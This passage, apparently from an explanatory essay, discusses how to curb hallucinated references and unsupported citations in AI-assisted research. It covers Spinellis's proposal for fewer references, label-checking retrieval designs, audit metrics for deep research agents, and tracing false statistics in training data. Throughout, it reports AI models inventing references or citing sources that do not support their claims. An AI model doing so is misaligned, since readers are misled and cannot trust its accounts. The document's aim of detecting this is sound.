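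In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis (2026) blames the length of reference lists. Spinellis first suggests that authors embed the official record of each reference in the PDF, using its DOI, a permanent identifier for a published work. Software could then compare these records with the publishers' data, which is more reliable than extracting references from printed text. But Spinellis doubts that this would address the real problem, which is that authors add many references only to look scholarly. A colleague had called invented references "very much typos" that do not change a paper's conclusions. If so, the papers did not need those references. Spinellis wants venues to require fewer references, each relevant to a specific claim, and to replace related-work sections with a recorded AI-assisted search of the literature.

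Citing fewer references would leave more time to check each one, but it might not make them more accurate, because most medical studies found no link between the error rate and the length of the reference list. Spinellis points out that Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity had no references, but Einstein was deriving a theory. A paper that reports how many hospitals use AI needs a source for that number, and removing the reference would make the claim harder to check.

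### Linking each claim to a passage

Some AI search tools already prevent most invented references by design. In a design Tay describes, the software retrieves real papers and gives each one a label, such as R1, which the language model must use in its citations. An ordinary program then checks every label in the draft against the list of retrieved papers, and the model has to rewrite the answer if a label is not on the list. This check is easy to test because it does not depend on the model's judgement. But it cannot check whether the cited paper supports the sentence, or whether the model took the claim from a different one.

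Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a more detailed record for deep research agents. It would connect each claim in a report to particular passages, through the steps of reasoning in between, and mark whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim. They suggest four measures of how easily a reader could audit the result:

- coverage, the share of claims with a complete path back to a source
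- soundness, the share of citations whose source supports the claim
- contradiction transparency, the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions
- audit effort, the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim

In one example, a report makes three claims and attaches four citations. Only one claim has a complete path, so the report scores 0.33 for coverage. Only one citation supports its claim, so it scores 0.25 for soundness. The report mentions none of the conflicts between its sources, so it scores 0 for contradiction transparency. A report with the full record scores 1 on all three.

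Rasheed and colleagues think unsupported citations result partly from how agents search. A typical system finds passages similar to the query in wording or subject. A study that found no benefit from a drug resembles the claim "the drug works" about as closely as a study that found one, so the search returns both. This explains why a citation so often leads to a page on the right subject that does not support the claim, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the model then processes the passages and could detect that they conflict.

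They also answer the objection that better models will make such records unnecessary. Even if every claim in a report were correct, a reader would still need to know which source supports which claim. This is convincing for statistics, because anyone reusing a number has to find the conditions that apply to it. The cost is less certain. They cite research in which similar records made other AI tasks cheaper, but their own paper is a proposal. They have not tested whether readers find more errors with such a record. The soundness score would usually come from another language model, which also makes mistakes. When researchers tested simpler fixes in the deep research system, the gain was only about five percentage points.

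### Source labels and tracing for training data

Developers could apply similar ideas to training data by labeling each document with its publisher, date or web address, so that a model learns where a statement appeared as well as what it says. Krestnikov's experiments left out this information. If false versions of a statistic came mostly from personal blogs and accurate ones from journals, a model might learn to prefer the accurate ones.

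However, a label records where a text appeared, which may not be where its numbers came from. Respected institutions and major news outlets published the claim that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much electricity as a search, so labels might make a model more confident in it. A date for the number would probably be more useful, because a model that had learned to connect 0.3 Wh per Google search with 2009 would have some basis for warning that the figure is old.

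Developers or outside researchers could also trace a model's answer back to its training documents, most simply by searching the corpus for long runs of words that match the answer. For a false statistic, this might turn up 200 articles with the same sentence. That would show how widely people had copied it, but not which article the model learned it from or where the number originated, so a person would still have to do the third check.

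Exact matching would also miss errors that a model rewords or gives with a different number, as often happened in the bushfire experiment. Other methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but they need far more computation. All tracing requires access to the training data, which outsiders have for open models such as Olmo 3 but not for the most widely used chatbots. Neither labels nor tracing seems to have been tested on a misattributed statistic.
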